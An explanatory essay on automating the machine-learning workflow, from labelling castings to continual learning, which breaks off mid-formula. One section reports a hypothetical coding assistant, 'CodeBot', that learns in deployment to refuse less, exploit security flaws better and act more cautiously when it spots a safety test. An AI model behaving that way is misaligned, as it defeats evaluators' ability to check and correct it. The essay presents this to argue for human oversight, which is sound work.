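# Automating the design, training and deployment of machine-learning models: can human iteration be removed?

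## What people do to build and maintain a model

A machine-learning model, such as a spam filter, speech recogniser or chatbot, is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Building one takes a lot of human work, and most of it is repeated. In a cycle called human iteration, people look at what the model gets wrong, change its data, design or settings, and train it again. Researchers have long tried to automate parts of this cycle. The field of automated machine learning (AutoML) produces programs that search for a good model and settings for a given dataset. More recently, developers have given larger parts of the cycle to agents, which are language models that plan, write and run code, read the results and continue without a person approving each step.

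A hypothetical factory casts metal parts and wants software to sort photographs of them into sound and defective. It has 100,000 photographs and no labels. A label (also called a tag or annotation) is the correct answer attached to an example, here "sound" or "defective". If an inspector needs 30 seconds to judge each photograph, labelling them all would take about 833 hours, which is close to five months of full-time work for one person. *Industrial object, machine part and defect recognition towards fully automated industrial monitoring* (2020) describes a real, public dataset of 7,348 photographs of pump-impeller castings in the same two categories. Labelling those at the same pace would take about 61 hours.

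### From the task to the labels

Someone first has to decide what the model is for and what would count as success. *Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2020) sets out a six-phase process for machine-learning projects, from defining the scope to maintaining the released model. In its example of a success criterion, manual quality inspection at a factory fails 3% of the time, so the business wants a failure rate below 3%, and the data scientists turn that into "accuracy above 97%".

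The translation loses something, because if 2% of castings are defective, a model that calls every casting sound reaches 98% accuracy without catching any defects. Studer and colleagues mention that data scientists might also optimise the share of faulty items the model catches, but how much to prioritise that depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A false reject wastes a good part, while a false accept lets a bad one travel further down the line, as *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) points out. A person has to set that trade-off, and may well want to revise it after seeing the mistakes a first model makes.

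People also have to define "defective", because a visible mark on a casting is not necessarily a reason to scrap it. The inspection system in *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026), which runs in series production, uses neural networks to find surface defects and a separate layer of rules, derived from the part's specification, to determine whether those defects breach the acceptance criteria.

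Engineers next collect data. Photographs of defective parts are scarce because a production line makes mostly good ones. Engineers often can't tell whether they have enough data until they have trained a model and seen it miss a whole class of crack. Then they collect more. Where too few samples exist, Studer and colleagues advise stopping the project or putting it on hold.

Cleaning the data means deciding which photographs to throw out or repair, such as blurred ones, duplicates and pictures of the wrong part. Some faults in the data only show up after training. Studer and colleagues cite an image classifier that recognised horses by the copyright tag on their pictures. Similarly, if most of the factory's defective castings had been photographed by one camera, a model could learn to recognise the camera instead of the defects. Its test scores would be excellent, and only a person who knows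 the production line would notice why.

Labelling takes a lot of discussion and rechecking, though it looks like the most mechanical stage. Bauer, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing*, photographed worn parts from two car gearboxes and sorted 15,588 image patches into OK and not OK. They first wrote rules under which light scratches and small, sporadic pits pass, larger ones fail, and oil residue passes. They settled edge cases by discussion. To check their labels, they trained models on four-fifths of the images, applied them to the remaining fifth, and looked again by hand at every image where the model's prediction differed from the label. Over successive rounds the number of mismatches fell from 1,161 to 543, 422 and 390, at which point this check turned up no more labels to change. They then reviewed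 635 images on which the model's confidence was below 0.75, and changed 106 of those labels, about one in six.

### Choosing and training the model

A photograph reaches the model as a grid of numbers. The model combines these with its own internal numbers, its weights, and puts out a score, say a probability *p* that the casting is defective. In a model that starts from scratch the weights are random and the score is worthless. Supervised training improves the weights with the help of labels. For each labelled photograph a formula called the loss measures how wrong the score was. A common choice is −ln *p* if the label is "defective" and −ln(1 − *p*) if it is "sound". When the inspector has labelled a casting defective and the model gives *p* = 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; at *p* = 0.1 it is about 2.30. The training program then calculates, for every weight, how the loss would change if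 that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − *η* × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

The program repeats this step many thousands of times. The learning rate, *η*, sets the size of each step. It is a hyperparameter, a setting that someone chooses before training and that training does not adjust. The number of layers in the network is another. If the learning rate is too large, the weights overshoot, and if it is too small, training wastes days of computing. Nobody can determine the right value from the data in advance, so people try several.

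The team must compare the attempts on photographs kept out of training, called the validation set, because a model can memorise its training examples. Since the team keeps whichever candidate scores best on this set, the score gradually comes to overstate how well the model handles new photographs. Studer and colleagues therefore recommend a separate test set, used only for the final evaluation.

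Most projects can start with a pretrained model instead of random weights. The model has already been trained on a large general dataset, and the team fine-tunes it by continuing the training on its own, smaller dataset. Bauer and colleagues used only pretrained models to flag defective parts, but still had to choose how much of each model to retrain. One model reached an F1 score of 91.3% with most of its weights frozen, while models they retrained in full scored above 96%. The F1 score combines the share of flagged parts that are truly defective with the share of defective parts that the model flags.

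In that study, the training data mattered more than the choice among six network designs, which made no major difference. The scores above 96% came from test images of the same kinds of part as the training images. When the researchers tested on a category of component missing from the training set, average F1 fell to between 63% and 71%. A factory that adds a new part to its line could see a similar drop, and it would have to photograph the part and have an inspector label the new images.

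Four families of methods each aim to reduce part of this work. Self-supervised learning trains a model on unlabelled data by hiding or altering part of each example and using the data itself as the answer, so people should not have to label large pretraining collections. Transfer learning reuses a model trained on one task or dataset as the starting point for another, so nobody has to collect and label a full-sized dataset for every new job. Few-shot learning, in which a model performs a new task from a handful of examples, would remove most of the work of assembling a training set. In active learning, the inspector still labels photographs, but the model selects which ones she labels next, which saves much of the 833 hours if it works.

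### Release, monitoring and rebuilding

In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 engineers responsible for models in live use and found that, contrary to their expectations, the work becomes less mechanical once a good model exists.

Release usually happened in stages. The casting model might first make predictions alongside the inspector without rejecting any parts, then reject parts on one line, then on all of them. The engineers in the interviews read the results at each stage and authorised the next one themselves. They also kept changing the tests. At one company, three people reviewed the queue of failed predictions every week, and analysts then collected more examples like these for the validation set.

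Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives, or in the right answers for that data. Studer and colleagues list ageing sensors and software updates among its causes; in the factory it could be a new alloy or a replaced lamp. The model keeps giving verdicts as before, so its performance degrades without warning, as *Trimming the Risk* (2024) observes of inspection systems. The correct answers may arrive late or never. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that feedback always took at least two weeks. Automatic alarms are less useful than they could be because so many are false. Another engineer estimated that 90% needed no immediate action, and someone has to identify the ones that do.

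Retraining is the most automated step. Many of the companies retrained on a schedule, at intervals from an hour to a few months. None of the engineers reported a scientific way of setting the interval, and one described it as "finger to the wind". But retraining needs fresh labels, which the inspector has to supply. *Trimming the Risk* warns that using the model's own verdicts as labels instead is likely to add errors to the training data on just the difficult cases where the model is weakest.

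Eighteen interviews are a small sample, and they date from 2021 and 2022, before agents that write and run their own experiments were in general use. They are good evidence of how companies divided the work at the time, but we can infer little from them about what software could take over now.

### A scale for automation

*AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2021) proposed seven levels for rating AutoML tools, based on which of a data scientist's subtasks a tool performs.

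| Level | What the software does | Example in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; people write all the code | Research on new algorithms |
| 1 | Runs a standard learning algorithm | A code library for one type of classifier |
| 2 | Also tunes and compares alternative models, as a separate step | Weka |
| 3 | Learns and tunes in one joint search | Auto-WEKA |
| 4 | Also turns raw data into informative inputs (feature engineering) | ML Bazaar |
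| 5 | Also attaches labels and builds the training and test sets (prediction engineering) | None |
| 6 | Also formulates the task, sums up the results and recommends what to do | None |

The step to Level 4 is small for photographs because neural networks construct their own features during training. The step to Level 5 accounts for the factory's 833 hours. Formulating the task (Level 6) was still entirely manual in 2021, and Karmaker and colleagues suspected that researchers avoided it because it depends on talking to people and is hard to score.

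The scale's level definitions leave out data cleaning and all work after release. Karmaker and colleagues leave the post-release work to data scientists and software engineers. Even if a Level 6 tool built the casting model from start to finish, someone would still have to monitor it after release. A newer scale, which appears in both *A Survey of Data Agents* (2025) and *Data Agents* (2026), draws on the levels of driving automation and runs from L0 to L5 according to who is in charge. At L3 an agent runs whole data pipelines under human supervision, and at L4 it runs them without supervision.

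### Three meanings of "no human iteration"

Those two scales measure different things. Claims that a model can be built "without people" also differ, because the phrase can mean no manual labour, no human decisions or no human approval.

If no manual labour is left, software labels the castings, trains the model and installs it, but people may still decide what counts as a defect and which experiment to try next. The companies in the interviews had automated some of this work. Their engineers were glad to have retraining run on a schedule but wanted to choose experiments themselves, and some distrusted the habit of running more experiments just to keep the processors busy.

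If people make no decisions, software also decides what counts as a defect, how serious a false accept is and when to retrain. The plant manager might still have to approve each version. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) object in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that current AI outsources its learning to human experts. They are referring to labour and decisions, and hardly to approval.

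No human approval means that a new version goes live without anyone's consent. This requires no intelligence, so a nightly script that retrains the casting model and installs it qualifies, even if people chose every setting in the script. Some arrangements fall in between. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) distinguishes systems that act only after a human approves, systems that act and then inform someone, and systems that act independently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow from what an agent is capable of. That seems right for approval in particular, because the factory can stop requiring the manager's signature without changing its software, but it can't make the software able to define a defect just by deciding to.

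### Where a released system can change

The released models described so far stay fixed until a person or a scheduled process replaces them. Some systems also change through experience while in use, which is called continual learning. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three places where this change can occur.

A system can hold what it learns from new examples in three places. The first is its context, the text and images available to the model during a single session. An inspector could show a general-purpose chatbot five borderline castings with her verdicts and get better answers, but only for the rest of that conversation. The second is external memory, which the system writes to and consults later, so her verdicts are still available next week although the weights have not changed. Both are already widely used.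 The third is the weights themselves (or, more broadly, the system's parameters, including how its component models connect), which would change in response to the castings the system processes. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe this as an area of active research. *Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes between updating a separate module and updating weights that all tasks share. Separate modules interfere less with older skills, but the system must then pick the right module for each input.

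Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count one-off fine-tuning by a user or new versions from the developer as continual learning, because neither is a continuous, autonomous adaptation to experience. Automatic retraining falls outside continual learning for the same reason, since it produces a new, separate version each time a schedule or monitor triggers it. For example, a casting model that a script replaces every night does not change between replacements.

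## Four views on whether that work will end

People who agree on what human iteration consists of still disagree about how much of it software can and should take over. Some expect AI agents to absorb the existing pipeline one step at a time. Others think that even a fully automated pipeline would lack the main thing, a system that learns by itself. Still others expect people to keep setting goals, judging data and checking results. And some would require a person to approve whatever a model learns in use, however well the learning works. Several of the people below hold parts of more than one view.

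### Agents take over the pipeline step by step

In the 1950s, programs that adjusted their own models from data were new enough that the practice was given a name, "machine learning". Today few people think of adjusting weights as a job for humans. Kedziora, Musial and Gabrys (2020), in *AutonoML*, describe AutoML as the attempt to extend this automation to the rest of the workflow. They hope it will make model-building faster, more consistent, less prone to human error and open to non-specialists. They also list risks, including job losses and misuse by people who don't understand the tools. They acknowledge that most of the workflow was still manual in 2020.

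AI companies now have the same ambition for their own research. In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI set a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that one of the company's biggest priorities is to remove whatever prevents it from "closing the loop", so that AI models help build better ones.

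Amodei mentioned Amdahl's law in this connection. It is a formula from computer engineering for how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. If software takes over a fraction *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If agents took over 90% of the hours in the casting project and finished that work instantly, the project would go at most ten times as fast, because people would still need the remaining tenth of the time. At 99%, the limit would be a hundred times. Each remaining human step therefore limits speed more as agents take over the others, which gives a company that wants speed a reason to remove all of them.

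How much of this work is already automated depends on the measure. Amodei distinguishes several stages in software engineering: models write 90% of the lines of code, then all of them, then do 90% of engineers' tasks from start to finish, then all of today's tasks. He said Anthropic had reached the first stage but called it a very weak criterion, and he estimated the total speed-up from coding models at only 15–20%.

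He was most confident about tasks whose results can be verified, such as coding, which he expected models to do end to end within one or two years, barring a major disruption. He was a little less sure about writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars, although he said skills already carry over from verifiable tasks to others. Building a model involves both kinds of task. A program can compute the score on a validation set, but there is no answer for it to look up when deciding whether a light scratch should count as a defect. So the step-by-step view seems strongest for training and tuning, and weaker for the decisions that precede them. The 2028 target is also only a company's statement of intent.

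### The system has to learn by itself

Even if agents ran the casting factory's whole pipeline, the model on the line would still learn nothing from the castings in front of it. Dupoux and colleagues described this in March 2026 as the real deficiency. They argue that larger training sets can't fix it, because the world keeps changing and always contains rare cases that the data missed. A toddler with a new toy can choose for herself whether to poke at it, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions or imagine what else the toy could do. In AI, these ways of learning are separate research fields, each with its own data and training recipe, and engineers combine the recipes in a fixed order that they found by trial and error.

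Their proposed architecture has three parts. System A learns from observation, for example by self-supervised learning. A rule turns each raw example *x* into an input and a target, and training minimises the average loss:

*θ*\* = arg min E[ loss( *f*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*x*<sub>in</sub>), *x*<sub>target</sub> ) ]

Here *f*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the model with weights *θ*, and E is the average over the data. For a casting, the input could be a photograph with one patch blanked out, and the target would be the missing patch. System A handles huge datasets well and finds general patterns in them. But people have to supply the data and the rule, the system has no way to choose which data to get next, and it is poor at telling causes from correlations.

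System B learns from action. At each moment *t* the world is in a state *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, the system takes an action *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, and a reward *r* measures how well that went. The system looks for a way of acting that maximises

E[ *r*(*s*<sub>0</sub>, *a*<sub>0</sub>) + *γ* *r*(*s*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>1</sub>) + *γ*² *r*(*s*<sub>2</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub>) + … ]

where *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Children learn to walk roughly like this, by trying and falling. System B can discover solutions that nobody has demonstrated, but it often needs an enormous number of attempts, and someone has to specify the reward.

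Each system can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. If System A can predict what a push will do, System B doesn't have to try every push. System B can select System A's input, much as an infant chooses what to look at by turning its head. Game-playing programs such as MuZero already combine prediction and action, but engineers fixed the combination in advance.

System M (for "meta-control") would take over that job from the engineers. It would monitor a few summary signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty or a robot's energy level, without handling the raw images or movements. It would respond by connecting and disconnecting the other parts, so that it could switch System A or B between learning and merely operating, give them targets or rewards, or replay old experiences from a memory store. At the factory, if prediction error jumped after someone replaced a lamp, System M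 might store the odd photographs and start System A learning from them, mixed with older ones. Dupoux and colleagues say that researchers, engineers and students fill the role of System M in today's AI.

The three parts are hard to build because they depend on one another. System A needs the data that System B's actions produce, System B needs System A's picture of the world, and System M needs reliable error signals from both. Dupoux and colleagues propose a solution that imitates evolution. Each simulated agent starts with parameters *φ*, comparable to genes, that determine its System M and the starting state of A and B. A and B then learn throughout a simulated life while M stays fixed. At the end, a fitness function scores the whole life, and an outer loop adjusts *φ* to raise later agents' scores. Each life gives the outer loop only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect to need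 millions of lives, each with learning over millions of data points, which makes at least a trillion data points in total.

Dupoux and colleagues describe the fitness function and the environments as the only parts that people would still make by hand. Their plan thus removes the labour and most of the decisions from human iteration, but someone still has to specify what counts as doing well.

They admit that they can offer only a blueprint, and that fully autonomous systems able to learn across many domains are "probably decades away". Some fragments exist, such as active learning, which selects data, and some reinforcement-learning programs (the AI counterpart of System B), which preferentially replay the experiences that surprised them most. But the paper contains no experiment in which A, B and M work together. The comparison with animals shows that autonomous learning is possible, but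 I don't think it shows that software has to learn that way to replace the people who maintain a casting model.

The reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton come to a similar conclusion from a different starting point. Dupoux and colleagues cite their 2025 argument that models which never interact with an environment can't learn anything beyond current human knowledge. Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. That is hard to reconcile with Dupoux and colleagues' plan to use millions of simulated lives, although simulation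 in that plan mainly gives the agent a good start. The two groups also differ on how hard the problem is. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data, "totally curable".

### Is the lack of continual learning a serious obstacle?

In 2025 and 2026 a public dispute developed over whether language models can do most human jobs without continual learning in their weights. Patel (2025) opened it in June of that year. By his own estimate, he had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce his podcast. He concluded that large companies make little use of the models because getting humanlike work out of them is hard, not because managers resist change. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the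 next few years. He later told Amodei that a model might do a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript, but that he can't help it improve over the months as he would a human editor.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that this emphasis on continual learning was "important and correct". He pointed out that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and manage because they keep learning. He imagines a superintelligence that starts out knowing little, like a brilliant and eager 15-year-old, and learns to be a programmer or a doctor after release, so deployment would include a period of trial and error.

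Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added that AI companies were paying suppliers to build training environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. If a system that learned like a person were close, he reasoned, there would be little point in teaching models these skills beforehand. When they spoke in February, Amodei answered that the companies want enough variety for the model to generalise, rather than coverage of every skill. Earlier language models generalised, he said, once developers trained them on a broad sample of the internet instead of a narrow collection of fiction.

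Some of Patel's opponents think a solution is close. Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might turn out to be "not as difficult as it seems", and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Others think no solution is needed. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI called continual learning "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that clever people can't resist whether or not it matters, and expected larger systems to end up with something indistinguishable from the human ability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the more modest claim that models could transform the world without it. Transformer reports all four statements.

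By February 2026 Amodei thought that existing training, together with what models learn within their context, might be enough for AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a data center". A context of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) holds as much text as a person reads in days or weeks. A coding agent that reads a whole codebase into its context can pick up what a new employee might need six months to learn. Amodei also saw a "good chance" that within a year or two a single model would learn on the job, possibly just through longer contexts.

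Patel replied that programmers are unusual in keeping such a complete written record of their work. He also said that context lengths had barely grown in two years and that users see models get worse when the context is very long. The claim about context lengths looks weak, since Transformer lists several models that accept one to two million tokens, against 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Amodei said that quality drops when a company offers a longer context than it trained the model on, which he considers an engineering problem.

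Their main disagreement is over whether a worker's experience fits into a context or a set of notes. In August 2026 Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, compared today's systems to a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one tries it once and leaves notes for the next. He argued that no student will play well at the first attempt, however long the line. The analogy is persuasive for some skills. An inspector can write down that small, sporadic pits pass inspection, but perhaps not how she tells a crack from a shadow. However, the analogy leaves out that a model's context can hold hundreds of her labelled photographs as well as her notes.

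Patel still thinks continual learning is needed, although by August 2026 he was writing mostly about what would follow once it arrived, and he gave no date. In February, Amodei gave more weight to the possibility that continual learning is unnecessary than he had the previous summer, but the two positions are compatible. The change of mind Sutskever reported in his interview was about releasing AI gradually, which he now considers more important. Douglas's forecast runs until the end of 2026, and in August Patel still described continual learning as yet to arrive.

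This dispute matters less to whether human iteration can be removed than the participants imply. Their standard is an employee who gets better at a job over months. But a factory could keep improving its casting model through automatic retraining alone if its pipeline could collect labels, retrain and test without human help.

### People keep the goals and the checking

The most complete version of the automated pipeline, which Kedziora and colleagues call autonomous machine learning, or AutonoML, predates today's agents. AutonoML systems design, build, deploy and maintain models for particular problems, while people ideally only set up the task and supply expert knowledge. Unlike ordinary AutoML, an AutonoML system has to detect when its model is getting worse and adjust it as conditions change over its lifetime.

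Kedziora and colleagues' framework starts from a standard building block that contains a model, the algorithm that sets the model's parameters, an evaluator that measures accuracy, and controls for the data going in and out. An interface passes requests to these parts and reports back. Because every block has the same kind of interface, a larger system can swap one for another or chain several together. The researchers present this as one possible way to integrate existing research and do not claim it is the best. They also do not want to exclude people from decisions that rely on machine learning.

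Two of them then took up the question of what people would do in such a system. Khuat, Kedziora and Gabrys (2022), in *The Roles and Modes of Human Interactions with Automated Machine Learning Systems*, argue that AutoML should remove the necessity for human engagement, "not the option". Their main reason is that these systems exist to support human decisions, and an accuracy figure means little unless one knows which decision it supports. Listeners may put up with a music service when they dislike 40% of what it recommends, but a false-positive rate of 20% in recommended criminal convictions would be appalling. Fairness also has many technical definitions, some of which contradict each other, so someone has to choose which one the software enforces. People also know things about a problem that the data lack, and a tool that hides its workings makes it hard for them to contribute that knowledge.

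Khuat and colleagues use chess to illustrate where automation is heading. Mac Hack, in the late 1960s, relied on about 50 rules from human experts. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 using a book of openings written by humans, and grandmasters adjusted it between games. AlphaZero, in 2017, learned by playing against itself, and strong players now study its successors' moves. An equivalent AutoML system would do everything except formulate the problem and understand its context, which they call the likely "last bastion" of necessary human involvement. A person would still have to define success for the casting factory, because it has no equivalent of the chess rules that define winning.

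They don't expect even this limit to last forever. Their more durable claim is that people are unlikely ever to give up supervisory oversight. That is a prediction about what people will want, so an agent that could draft a good definition of "defective" would not refute it. The plant manager, who is responsible for the parts that fail, might still insist on approving the definition. But chess also suggests a weakness in this view. If people learn more from the system than they can teach it, their checks may stop catching its mistakes.

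### Learning in use stays behind human approval

A model that learns from its users raises a further problem, because a person may check it carefully before release and still know little about it six months later. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, is about this problem. Developers today train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it. When a government institute tests the frozen model for dangerous abilities, the result remains valid until the next version, because users get the same model the institute tested. If the weights change with every conversation, the result gradually stops applying.

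The essay illustrates this with an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, which updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with known security flaws. Its behaviour can then change without any attacker. It becomes better at exploiting security flaws by talking to researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons. Other users object to refusals, and because most of them turn out to have honest purposes, an update that rewards user satisfaction makes CodeBot refuse less often. It might also come to recognise the formal, systematic style of a safety test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere.

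Catastrophic forgetting is another route, because safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else and new learning could overwrite it. Constant testing is not an easy remedy, because the model would also learn from the tests. Mistakes would be hard to undo as well. An engineer can delete a harmful document from a system's external memory, but has no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

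Others share the worry. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at a conference on lifelong learning, notes that many methods of evaluation and alignment (getting a model to behave as intended) assume a single, static base model. Dupoux and colleagues, who want systems to learn freely, acknowledge that greater autonomy makes it harder to guarantee that a system keeps to its intended objectives. They suggest that people may need to audit System M and be able to intervene in it.

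If a test is valid only for the weights that evaluators tested, there is a case for human approval. The surest way to keep the test valid is to let a separate copy of the model learn, test that copy, and have a person approve the result before users get access to it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a less strict approach, which would let the deployed model keep changing within limits and under continuous monitoring. In February 2026, Amodei speculated about a stricter one, in which developers might keep AI systems safe by not giving them continual learning at all, possibly under an international treaty, though he remained sceptical.

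Patel thinks that approval before release will stop making sense. If a company updates its base model every day from millions of working sessions, there is no clear point between training and deployment at which to approve it, so he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections. He also expects commercial pressure against any delay. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June. If the model had learned mainly from deployment, that delay would have meant four months of lost learning, during which a competitor with a worse model could have caught up.

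CodeBot is a thought experiment, and the essay contains no measurements of how quickly a real model would drift from its test results. The Initiative itself considers continual learning at the scale of the leading models fairly distant by the standards of AI forecasts. The work of approving a model would also depend heavily on how often it changes, since a plant manager can sign off a new casting model every week but not after every casting.

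### Where the views part

Experiments can help to settle much of this disagreement, including whether people will still be needed for labelling and data work. Researchers in the AutoML programme assume that software can take over most of it, while Dupoux and colleagues think that choosing what to learn from will need human experts until something like System M exists. Hardly anyone doubts that software can search for a good model design, although the gearbox study suggests that the data may matter more than the design.

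Whether agents can run the whole cycle unattended matters most for OpenAI's 2028 target and for the prediction that people will keep supervising. Views differ on whether models can learn in use without losing what they already know. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable", Amodei estimates a year or two, and Dupoux and colleagues expect fully autonomous learners to take decades. The last question is whether anyone can check a model that keeps changing. If nobody can, better continual learning would strengthen the case for human approval, because developers would have more reason to release models that nobody could vouch for.

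## Learning from unlabelled data and a few examples

Labelling takes hundreds of hours in the casting project, and several methods are said to remove most of that work. Andrew Ng, of the computer-vision company Landing AI, makes a bold version of this claim in his letter *Building AI Systems No Longer Requires Much Data*. He writes that pretraining a large model takes a lot of data, but the data can be unlabelled, and adapting the model to a new task may take only dozens of labelled examples, or fewer. He adds that developers can perhaps launch products without collecting a test set. He makes an exception for structured data such as tables, though pretrained models now exist for these too. If he is right about photographs, the inspector could label 60 castings in half an hour and avoid the remaining five months of labelling.

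### How unlabelled data supply their own answers

In self-supervised learning, a rule turns each raw example into an input and a target. Dupoux and colleagues call this rule the "task generator", and it differs between text and images.

For text, the usual rule hides the next word. Given the sentence "The casting has a crack near the rim", the generator passes the first four words to the model and keeps "crack" as the target. The model assigns a probability to every word it knows, and the loss is again −ln *p*, where *p* is now the probability it gave to "crack". The generator then moves along one word and makes "near" the target. For a text of words *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub> and so on, the total loss is

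−[ ln *p*(*x*<sub>2</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>) + ln *p*(*x*<sub>3</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) + … ]

where the bar means "given". Training then proceeds just as it does with human labels. (In real systems the units are tokens.) A book of 100,000 words therefore supplies almost 100,000 answers at no labelling cost.

*DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), which presents Meta's image model of that name, points out that images are harder because they don't come in separate words. One solution is masked reconstruction. The generator cuts a photograph into, say, 196 square patches and hides 147 of them. The model sees the other 49 and predicts the hidden ones, and the loss is the average squared difference between the predicted and true pixels. To do this well for a casting, the model has to learn that rims are round and bolt holes evenly spaced. But some of its training is wasted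 on the exact grain of the metal, which it can't predict. Later methods therefore have the model predict a learned summary of each hidden patch instead of its pixels, and *DINOv3* reports that this produces more powerful, higher-level features.

In contrastive learning, the model has to recognise two altered versions of one photograph among versions of many others. The standard example is SimCLR, from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. It works as follows:

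1. The program takes a batch of *N* photographs and makes two versions of each by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. That gives 2*N* versions.
2. A network called the encoder turns each version into a list of numbers, *h*, known as its features.
3. A small second network turns *h* into a shorter list, *z*.
4. For two versions *i* and *j* of the same photograph, the program calculates the loss below and adjusts both networks to reduce it.

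ℓ<sub>*i*,*j*</sub> = −ln [ exp(sim(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>, *z*<sub>*j*</sub>)/*τ*) / Σ<sub>*k*≠*i*</sub> exp(sim(*z*<sub>*i*</sub>, *z*<sub>*k*</sub>)/*τ*) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The sum in the denominator runs over all the versions in the batch except *i*. Lowering the temperature *τ*, a hyperparameter, makes the loss more sensitive to small differences in similarity.

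Suppose a batch has two photographs, each in two versions, and *τ* = 0.5. If version *i* has a similarity of 0.9 to its true partner and 0.1 and 0.2 to the two versions of the other photograph, the loss is 0.37. If the similarity to its partner were only 0.1, the loss would be 1.17. Training reduces this loss, so it makes versions of the same photograph more similar and versions of different photographs less similar. *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that researchers now usually call this formula the InfoNCE loss. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) derives a very similar formula from ordinary learning with labels, which helps explain why features trained without labels are useful for classification.

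DINOv3 applies both approaches to images. One part of its loss compares different crops of a picture, and another trains the model to reconstruct features of hidden patches.

### Reusing the pretrained model

After pretraining, the encoder can turn a photograph of a casting into features, but it can't yet sort castings into sound and defective. The cheapest way to add that ability is to freeze the encoder and train a small classifier on its features:

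*p* = *σ*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

The function *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the list *w* and the number *b* change during training. The largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion weights and outputs 4,096 features, so a two-category classifier on top of it has just 4,097 numbers to learn. Some teams use a larger add-on, such as the one in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), which has about 2.1 million trainable weights, or around 0.03% of the whole. Freezing also suits a factory that keeps adding products, because weights that never change can't lose earlier skills. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) makes this point and builds an inspection system on the smallest frozen DINOv3.

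Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes more computation but lets the features themselves adapt, and this sometimes raises accuracy a lot. When Chen and colleagues transferred their largest SimCLR network to a dataset of car models, a classifier on frozen features got 60.0% right, and full fine-tuning got 92.1%. However, the same network trained from random weights reached 91.3%, so pretraining added little accuracy when the task had enough labels. On a dataset of textures, by contrast, frozen features scored 78.9%, slightly above fine-tuning and far above the 64.1% of a network trained from scratch.

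A large model can also memorise a small dataset. The language model *GLM-130B* (2022) began to overfit before finishing its first pass through the training data when it was fully fine-tuned on a standard set of language tasks.

Low-rank adapters are a compromise. Much of a network consists of large tables of weights. Instead of changing such a table *W*, an adapter leaves it frozen and adds the product of two thin tables:

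*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many, and training changes only those. The rank limits how complicated the correction can be, and a person or a search program has to choose it. The GLM-130B developers solved their overfitting with a different method that also trains few parameters. It trained 0.1% to 3% as many as full fine-tuning and gave comparable results.

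### Learning a new task from a handful of examples

With only three labelled castings of each kind, even a small classifier may latch onto accidents of those six photographs. Prototypical networks avoid this by hardly fitting anything. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, average the features of each category's examples to get a prototype, *c*<sub>*k*</sub>, and assign a new image to the nearest one. The probability of category *k* is

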